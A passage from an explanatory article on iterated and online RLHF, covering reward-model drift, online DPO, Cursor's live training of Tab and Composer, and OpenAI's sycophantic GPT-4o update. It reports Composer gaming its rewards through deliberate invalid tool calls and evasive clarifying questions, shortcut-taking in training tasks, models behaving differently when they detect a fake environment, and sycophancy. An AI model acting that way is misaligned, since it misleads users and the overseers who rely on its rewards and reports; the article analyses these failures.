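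Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to one trained on a static dataset, but the comparison wasn't fair because the iterated model had about 20% more data, better training settings, and a reward model that could process longer conversations. The team therefore ran a controlled test with the same settings and amount of data for both models. One trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the base dataset. The other trained on roughly 15,000 of those, 15,000 from models that generated several answers and kept the one an early reward model scored highest, and 15,000 from the iterated models. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data.

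This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of worse ones. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from the simpler method of keeping the best answer. It also doesn't measure preference drift, since the newer data came from better models as well as later dates.

The reward model's task got harder even with fresh data, because the differences between answers become subtler as the answers improve. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices in the base data, 70% in the data from the keep-the-best models and 67% in the iterated data.

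Meta adopted a similar routine for its Llama models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five RLHF versions, trained as new batches of comparisons arrived. The third was trained only on answers from the second and got worse at writing rhymes. The team addressed this forgetting by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds. Meta trained the reward model on all the available preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. This split makes sense if a reward model needs to recognise every kind of bad answer, including ones the policy no longer gives, while DPO works best on answers close to the policy's own.

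### Over-optimisation across rounds

Repeating the cycle could end over-optimisation, or it could let each new policy find new faults in each new reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this using a reward model with 7 billion weights, which they call the "gold" reward, in place of human judges. Much smaller reward models, most with 70 million weights, learned from its choices, and a policy with 410 million weights trained against them. The team also measured the quality of the policy's answers by the gold reward's standard. Each experiment ran for four rounds and, in nearly all cases, the team repeated it eight times.

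The gap between the small reward models and the gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold scores of policies that moved very far from the starting model (a KL divergence above about 200) fell below zero, but by the fourth round such policies' scores stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round under every design.

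Results depended heavily on which comparisons were used and where the policy started in each round. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample. Restarting from the original supervised model each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the weights before and after the previous round's training gave steady gains but didn't match restarting.

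Ackermann and colleagues did continue from the latest policy, and it worked well. One likely reason is their stronger KL penalty. They set β to 0.05, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, which let policies move much further in each round. If so, continuing is safe only while the policy stays where its reward model is accurate. Restarting avoids that problem but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

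The advice to pool all the data comes from an experiment in which the gold reward never changed, so a comparison from the first round was still correct in the fourth. Real preferences can change, which can make old comparisons wrong. NS-DPO addresses this problem by discounting older data. Neither team tested how to balance the wider coverage that old data provides against the risk that it is outdated.

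### Choosing which comparisons to request

Human judgements are slow to collect, so it helps to ask only for informative ones. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, developed an algorithm at Google DeepMind that chooses its comparisons and updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
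2. The reward model has 100 small add-on networks that share most of its weights but start from different random values. Each predicts the chance that a judge would prefer one answer to another.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the pair on which these predictions vary most and sends it to the judge.
4. The reward model learns from the judge's choices.
5. The policy then learns from the updated reward model, using the judged answers along with the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. It also practises on a further batch of prompts that the judge never sees.

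A judgement is more informative when the networks disagree than when they all predict a close contest. If all 100 networks give answer A a 50% chance, they predict that the two answers are about equally good, and a judgement would reveal little. The average is also 50% if half of them say 90% and the other half say 10%, but then a judgement would show which half is wrong. In one example, where the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

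To update the policy, the algorithm makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats its rival, and ε is a small positive number. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, for instance, the better answer gets a push of +0.11 and its rival −0.09. Without ε, the pushes would cancel exactly. The team found that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got sharply worse, and that adding ε prevented this without lowering the learning rate. A KL penalty also holds the policy near a running average of its own recent weights, so the reference policy moves along with it.

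With a Gemma model of 9 billion weights, the new algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The team also projects that a million choices with the new algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. That projection is much less certain than the tenfold gain, because it extends the fitted curve five times beyond the data for the new algorithm and 5,000 times for offline RLHF.

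Even the tenfold gain comes from a simulation. In place of human judges, it used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human choices. This reward model both supplied the labels and scored the final results, and its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning algorithm also assumes. Human judges disagree, get tired and change their minds, so with them some of the apparent disagreement between the networks could be noise that asking more questions would not resolve.

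Christiano and colleagues also chose questions by uncertainty, using a small group of reward models in the same way, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a poor selection rule can waste questions for a very long time. In one of their examples, answer C is best, and A and B are equally bad. The algorithm is uncertain how A and B compare with C, so it keeps sampling A and B, but it asks the judge to compare them with each other and learns nothing about C. Li and Yan instead draw one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy. Their guarantees cover a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

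### Does online training need a reward model?

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from choices, without a reward model. Their best version improved on offline RLHF but wasn't competitive with their online algorithm. But several other recent results favour direct methods such as online DPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs of answers, a judge labels them, and the DPO loss is used to update the policy.

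In theory, collecting fresh answers can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO on a fixed set of the starting policy's answers with DPO that draws a new batch from each updated policy. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more relevant answers. To reduce the error to δ, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/δ² in the worst case for the fixed method, but only as log(1/δ) for the online method. Reaching an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1 therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons with the fixed method and twice as many with the online one. The proof assumes large enough batches, a simple class of policies, and a judge whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and never change.

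In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the copy of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) that writes the answers received the newest weights, and measured the effect. Offline DPO never updated this copy, online DPO updated it after every training step, and semi-online DPO updated it after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards each answer for how far it beats the average of several answers to the same prompt.

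| Method | Chat: win rate on AlpacaEval | Mathematics: accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Most of the gain came from using reasonably fresh answers, and updating at every step added little. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps did as well as full online training, though the team found that interval too unstable for chat. Fresh answers helped on mathematics even though a program checked them against known solutions, so the benefit doesn't come only from correcting an outdated reward model.

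These results contradict Asghari and colleagues less directly than they might seem to, because the chat labels came from an existing reward model, which scored the new answers and picked the best and worst of each group. The training therefore relied on a reward model, even though DPO's loss didn't include one. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO across model sizes, and suggests that the separate preference model behind the new labels explains part of the gap. Without a reward model, every new pair needs its own judgement, but a reward model trained on a few thousand human choices can label any number of new answers.

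The reward model in the chat experiments never changed, so the policy could still exploit it. The reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the policy's answers grew longer during online and semi-online training. The team adjusted for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

### AI judges as a source of fresh labels

A developer can also ask a capable language model to compare the answers directly. The developer then doesn't have to wait for human labellers or fit a reward model, so every batch of new answers can be labelled within minutes.

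An AI judge's choices may not match those of a developer's labellers, though. The Llama 2 team found that GPT-4, which wasn't trained on their data, agreed with their labellers on 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of safety ones. The team's own reward models, one for each task, reached 63.2% and 64.5%. Judges have become much more capable since 2023, but that doesn't make their choices match the preferences of a particular group of users.

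The choice of judge can change which method looks best. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, an older version of GPT-4 scored Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO model a few points above the GRPO model, while GPT-4o scored the GRPO model about four points higher. A model trained on one judge's labels will also learn that judge's quirks, and evaluating it with the same judge will hide them. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI judge can lead to overfitting or degenerate answers.

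An AI judge can go out of date in the same way as a reward model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) presents a method that labels data with a small model and works well offline. The paper warns that online training may do less well unless the labelling model keeps up with the policy.

A judge's labels reflect preferences from the time of its training, so they help with preference drift only when the developer can write down what has changed, such as a new rule about medical advice, and put it in the judge's instructions. The labels won't show that users have come to dislike a certain tone, so someone has to ask the users.

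### What an update costs

Computing is only part of the cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment used about $25 of computing and, at the US minimum wage, $36 of human labour for 5,000 comparisons. For a large language model, the computing alone takes a long time. Each PPO step on the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, took about 330 seconds, and a run had 200 to 400 steps, so the last stage of training took between 18 and 37 hours, not counting the comparisons, the reward models or any tests.

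Full retraining also takes more compute with every round if developers pool their data. With eight equal rounds, retraining from scratch each time processes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 rounds' worth of comparisons, while a method that learns from each batch as it arrives processes eight. Asghari and colleagues called frequent retraining "computationally onerous" for this reason, although their own algorithm uses some of the compute it saves to write 16 answers to every prompt. Semi-online DPO is a more efficient compromise, because many machines can write answers in parallel while the weights they use stay the same.

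Small updates have drawbacks. A fault in one update carries over into the next unless developers restart from the original model. A narrow update can also damage other abilities. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Cheap updates also need as much testing as expensive ones. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. As training gets cheaper, testing is likely to take up a growing share of the cost and limit how often developers can release a new policy.

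## How can a deployed model learn from its own users?

Users continually react to a deployed model's answers without being paid. They accept or ignore its suggestions, keep or undo its code, complain, or rephrase their requests. A developer can turn these reactions into rewards, update the weights and release a new version within hours. These reactions are harder to interpret than a labeller's choice between two answers, because a user normally sees a single answer and often says nothing about it. The developer has to infer what the user wanted from what they did next.

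### Reactions as training signals

The common signals differ in what they measure, how soon they arrive and how they can mislead.

| Signal | What it measures | How soon it arrives | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the answer | Seconds, if at all | Few people vote, and those who do may not be typical |
| Suggestion accepted or rejected | Whether the user wanted it at that moment | Seconds | People accept code that they later rewrite |
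| Edit kept or reverted | Whether the work survived further use | Minutes to days | Code that nobody has read also survives |
| Complaint or rewritten request | What the user found wrong | The next message | It can look like a new request |
| Task outcome, such as passing tests | Whether the work succeeded | Minutes to hours | It covers only what the tests check |

In chat, complaints are far more common than praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, 4.8% repeated the request without feedback, and only 1.3% expressed satisfaction. Most satisfied users presumably leave without saying so, but users who give up also leave, and the log looks the same in both cases.

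In long conversations, corrections make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which labelled every turn of 109 conversations, found feedback in a smaller share of later messages, but still more than half. Long conversations are unusual, since the WildChat average is 2.5 turns, and many probably run long because something went wrong. The same paper reports mixed results from training models on users' complaints.

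A written complaint contains more information than a score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. A reward model that learned from the expert's full written judgements was much harder to over-optimise than one that learned only from the expert's scores. Users' comments are shorter and less careful than an expert's, so the benefit may be smaller in live use.

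### Accepted suggestions and Cursor's Tab model

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has published unusually detailed accounts of live training. The editor became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but the accounts use the old name.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

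0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15. The best policy shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and train a separate filter to hide weak suggestions, as GitHub Copilot did in 2022. The Tab team preferred to train the policy not to produce them.

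It used a policy gradient method, which rests on the following result:

gradient of the average reward = average of R(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did (including showing nothing), and R is the reward. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Each user reaction therefore pushes the policy towards or away from that action, in proportion to the reward.

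The formula holds only if the actions come from the policy being trained. Suppose one version of Tab rarely offers long suggestions, and only when they are almost certainly right. People accept most of them, so the update makes long suggestions more common, and soon the model also offers poor ones. The acceptance rate in the old data is still high, so training on that data again would make long suggestions even more common. Only users' reactions to the new version can show that the change has gone too far.

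To get those reactions, the team has to release each new checkpoint to users. Releasing it and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and people made as many requests as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from removing suggestions they didn't want.

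### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions built to resemble real ones as closely as possible.

It is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. A simulated computer can be a problem too. According to Federico Cassano of Cursor, in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake, and it behaves differently in training than in production. Cursor therefore added a second kind of training that uses live sessions:

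1. The current checkpoint serves users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
4. The team runs the new version through its test suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One of these, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
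5. If the results are good, the team releases the new checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on older data would make the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, each update needs a large batch because the rewards are very noisy.

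In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, live training of Composer 1.5 produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stayed in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and its post gives no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. All three measures improved, but they aren't independent evidence of better answers. People dislike waiting, so some of the drop in complaints may be due to the shorter wait.

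Cursor's later reports don't include new results from the live loop. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes a less direct use of the same signals. The team uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find where a model is weak, then writes evaluations and harder training tasks for the next model. This is slower than training directly on users' reactions, but it lets people interpret those reactions first.

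### How Composer exploited its rewards

Live training made Composer worse in two ways before the team corrected the rewards. One problem involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. The team fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

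The other problem was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a reply without an edit couldn't lose points for bad code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but nothing in the reward penalised asking too many. The share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply, but the team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Its post doesn't give the new formula.

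The Tab reward has the same structure, because showing nothing earns zero, which is better than a probable rejection. This is intended for Tab, since the programmer can carry on typing. But someone who has asked Composer for a change still needs it, so the reward should penalise doing nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will object. They describe each attempted hack as, in effect, a bug report. The argument depends on users noticing the fault and disliking it. The missing edits were found through monitoring, and users may never object to flattery, which is one reason training on their approval is risky.

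Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an AI agent deleted a feature from a working program and the model in training had to rebuild it. In one case the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. The developers found these shortcuts with automated monitoring tools, without user complaints. Live use may therefore add fewer safeguards than the bug-report argument implies, though it includes faults that no simulation contains.

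### Reinforcement learning from user conversations

When chat users complain about an answer, they often explain what a better one would contain. Jin and colleagues, at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used WildChat conversations to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

One of their methods has the model rewrite an answer that drew a complaint. If the user asked for statistics, for instance, the model adds some. The original and the rewrite form a comparison for DPO, with the rewrite as the winner. Another method covers requests that drew no comment. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them given a persona, which is a summary of the user's past conversations. The best and worst answers form the comparison. Both methods also include the persona in the prompt during DPO training, so that the policy learns which answers suit which kind of person.

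The team asked OpenAI's o3 to judge, as the user might, whether each new answer was better than ChatGPT's original. The original Llama model won 32.5% of the time, and the model trained on rewrites won 52.0%. A model trained on fresh answers, written without seeing the complaint or ChatGPT's answer, won 46.3%. About 14 points of the 20-point gain therefore came from ordinary preference training, and about 6 from what users had written. In a small human study, ten participants judged 50 turns each and preferred each trained model to the original Llama about 73% of the time.

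The rewriting method gained 23.4 points when the team filtered the data and only 2.5 when it didn't. The filter discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Filtering makes sense because some user feedback is harmful, contradicts the user's earlier requests or comes with a poor prompt. But the filter relies on an older reward model, so if people's tastes have changed since that model was trained, it could discard the comments that show the change.

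These experiments used stored logs rather than a live feedback loop. The people in WildChat were reacting to ChatGPT, but the team had Llama reconstruct the assistant's side of each conversation to avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs. A complaint may therefore refer to a fault that the reconstructed answer doesn't have. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from training a deployed model on reactions to its own answers, but they didn't test this.

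### Online Experiential Learning

Many reactions come as text without a score, such as an error message from a software tool or a customer's account of what happened next. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, from Microsoft Research, presents a method (OEL) for learning from such text without a reward.

After a batch of sessions, the model reads the records one by one and writes down general lessons, adding them to its notes from the earlier ones. Training then transfers the notes into the weights. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, has the notes e in its prompt. The model in training, the student, sees the same situation x without the notes and writes a response y. The training adjusts the student to reduce

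L = average over tokens t of KL( π_student(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(·|e, x, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the response up to token t. In RLHF, the KL term only keeps the policy close to a reference. Here it is the whole objective, and it pulls the policy towards what the same model would do if it had the notes in front of it. The developer then releases the updated model, collects new sessions and repeats the process. Only the records have to leave the user's side, because the training never runs anything in the user's own environment.

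The experiments used two text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, it had to cross a 3 × 3 grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it had to push a box to a target. The table shows the share of games that two small Qwen3 models won.

| Game and model | Source of experience | Experience in the prompt | Experience trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | None | 7.5% | – |
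| | Raw records of games | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| | Lessons from those games | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | None | 7.3% | – |
| | Lessons from a larger model's games | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| | Lessons from its own games | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Training on raw records achieved almost nothing, so writing lessons from them matters. In Frozen Lake, the larger model's lessons were less useful to the smaller model than the smaller model's own, perhaps because they relied on strategies it couldn't carry out. This is another reason to use data from the current version. Later rounds brought further gains, and the student lost little of its other abilities because it trains on its own responses.

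The games in these experiments always give true messages and keep the same rules, but a user's comments can be mistaken or apply only to that day's work. OEL has no step that checks whether a lesson is right. The experiments included no human users, so they don't show how often the method would train a user's mistake into the weights.

Composer 2.5's developers used a similar technique to correct individual mistakes. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one of them names a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects the final reward. The developers therefore insert a reminder that lists the available tools just before the mistake. They train the model to give the same probabilities without the reminder as it does with it. The developers choose which behaviour to correct, whereas in OEL the model generates the lessons itself.

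### Continual learning as a service

GRPO is an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It doesn't suit live sessions, because a developer can't have a customer repeat the same conversation. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) stores each session and trains on it repeatedly to get more out of it.

Their system runs behind an ordinary chat interface. It keeps recent sessions in a replay buffer and uses random batches of them to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. It then loads the updated adapter into the running model. The published procedure doesn't include regression tests like Cursor's before an update reaches users.

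Reusing sessions conflicts with the need for on-policy data. The system manages the conflict by calculating how much more likely the current policy is than the old one to give the stored response:

ρ = π_current(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

It then limits the effect of this ratio. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, for example, a response that earned a good reward stops changing the policy once the policy has become 20% more likely to give it. The system also deletes sessions after a set number of updates. With one of the algorithms, results improved as this number rose from 1 to 25, but training became unstable at 50. The algorithm that worked best overall remained stable at 50.

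In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights had to follow complicated rules in its system prompt while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Before training, the defender followed the rules 27.2% of the time. After 100 scenarios, it followed them 75.2% of the time with the best algorithm, which also learns from written feedback, and 49.0% of the time with PPO. Putting examples from past scenarios in the prompt instead of training the model gave 24.1%, which was no improvement.

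This is good evidence that a model can learn quickly from a few sessions when the reward is reliable. An automatic checker decided whether each response had broken a rule, which is a much clearer signal than a thumbs up or an unexplained silence. With noisy rewards, replay could compound the errors, since the system would train on each misread reaction many times.

### One shared model, or one for each user?

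All these methods can update a single model for everyone, a separate model for each organisation, or a small adapter for each user. A shared model has the most data, and its data are more varied. Jin and colleagues found that a training set drawn from 1,268 users gave better results than one of equal size drawn from 10.

When users share one model, each person's reactions also change everyone else's answers. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred full, informative responses and 36% preferred concise ones. An update that makes answers longer would please the larger group but make the model worse for the smaller one.

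Privacy is also a problem, because a shared model trained on one company's code might reproduce it for outsiders. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) lets individual users opt out of training and excludes accounts that belong to organisations. The policy took effect for Copilot on 24 April 2026. GitHub says Copilot's models had already improved after training on data from Microsoft employees. Cursor doesn't train on data from anyone who turns on Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. These exclusions also bias the training data. A bank's programmers may work very differently from hobbyists, but the model learns mainly from people who are free and willing to share their code.

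A separate model for each organisation would reduce both problems, and Cursor is exploring the idea, but a single organisation may produce too little data. Suppose people accept 30% of suggestions and an update raises the figure to 31%. To detect that change with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 33,000 suggestions from each version. Tab's whole user base could supply them within minutes. A firm whose programmers see 5,000 suggestions a day in total would need about two weeks, by which time Cursor might have released dozens of shared versions. A single programmer who sees 200 a day would need almost a year.

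Adapters for individual users therefore depend on richer signals, such as written corrections, or on larger improvements. They do have privacy advantages, because one person's data need not affect anyone else's model and deleting the adapter deletes what it learned, whereas one person's influence is hard to remove from shared weights.

Storing a separate adapter for each user is less expensive than training one. An adapter for a model with 8 billion weights might take up 80 megabytes, so a million of them would need 80 terabytes, which a large company can afford. To train a single adapter while still answering requests, Fallah and colleagues used two high-end chips, one for each task. A provider with a million users would have to share hardware between users or train each adapter while its user is away. Testing is harder still, because each adapter produces a different policy, and a developer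 can't examine a million policies as closely as one shared model.

Jin and colleagues compromise by using the same weights for everyone and adding a persona, a description of the individual user, to the prompt. For the model trained on rewrites, adding the persona during use raised the win rate on personalisation from 54.6% to 62.5% but slightly lowered the win rate on following instructions, from 45.5% to 44.5%. The shared model learns to use personas, and the software can rewrite a user's persona whenever their preferences change, without retraining the model.

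## What goes wrong when user approval is the training signal?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered people when it shouldn't have. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

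### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made each update to the model by training a base model on examples of ideal answers, then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The weight on each signal shaped the finished model's behaviour. Staff often tested many small changes separately before combining them into one model.

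The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' votes can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward based on them probably added to the sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse.

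This was an early assessment, and the post describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's unclear how much of the damage the votes caused. It's also unclear how new this use of votes was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes votes as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, read OpenAI's longer account as saying that the company had used votes this way for the first time.

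The update passed its review. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users, whereas flattery harms users who mean well. In the A/B test, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test's measures included user votes, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether or not its answers are better.

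Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Despite these impressions, OpenAI chose to release the update, which had good test results. Willison considers that decision the biggest mistake.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions added to every conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

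OpenAI then changed its release process so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the A/B results are good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

### How several small changes can flip an answer

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 1.0. The developer combines the scores as

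total = (1 − w) · accuracy + w · approval

where w is the weight on approval. The candid answer leads by 0.4 − w, so the flattering answer wins once w passes 0.4. The table uses the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with a reference policy that gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1.

| Weight on approval | Total, candid | Total, flattering | How often the policy is candid | Average approval |
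|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 73% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 27% | 0.84 |

Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and three separate changes each raise it by 0.1. With any one of these changes the policy is usually candid, but with all three it usually flatters. Average approval rises from 0.47 to 0.84, so an A/B test that counted thumbs-ups would show a large improvement.

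### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

The example assumes that people approve of flattery, and controlled studies support this up to a point. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took either their side or the other side.

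Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. In the live chats, endorsement also made people feel 25% more in the right and made them 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

These experiments had no neutral reply, so their results could reflect either a liking for flattery or a dislike of criticism. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell when the replies became sycophantic.

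*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a similar result from 200 people who each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction at 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so the accuracy-first version may have lost points for how it disagreed.

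The studies suggest that people penalise candour more reliably than they reward heavy flattery. If so, training on approval should make a candid model more agreeable, but not produce the extreme flattery of the GPT-4o update. Reward over-optimisation may explain that flattery, with the reward model still giving higher scores to more validating responses after people had stopped preferring them. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether this happened.

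Offline tests can miss the problem when their questions contain no opinion from the user for a sycophantic model to agree with. In Naveed and Fain's benchmark results, all four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

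### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with it. Let M_agree be the average of exp( r(x,y)/β ) over the agreeing answers, and M_correct the same average over the answers that correct the user. At the optimum, training changes the rate of agreement by

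p(1 − p) · ( M_agree − M_correct ) / Z(x)

Agreement therefore grows exactly when M_agree is larger. Because of the factor p(1 − p), it changes little if the model almost always corrects the mistake to begin with. The averages are of exponentials, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if the typical agreeing answer scores lower than the typical correction.

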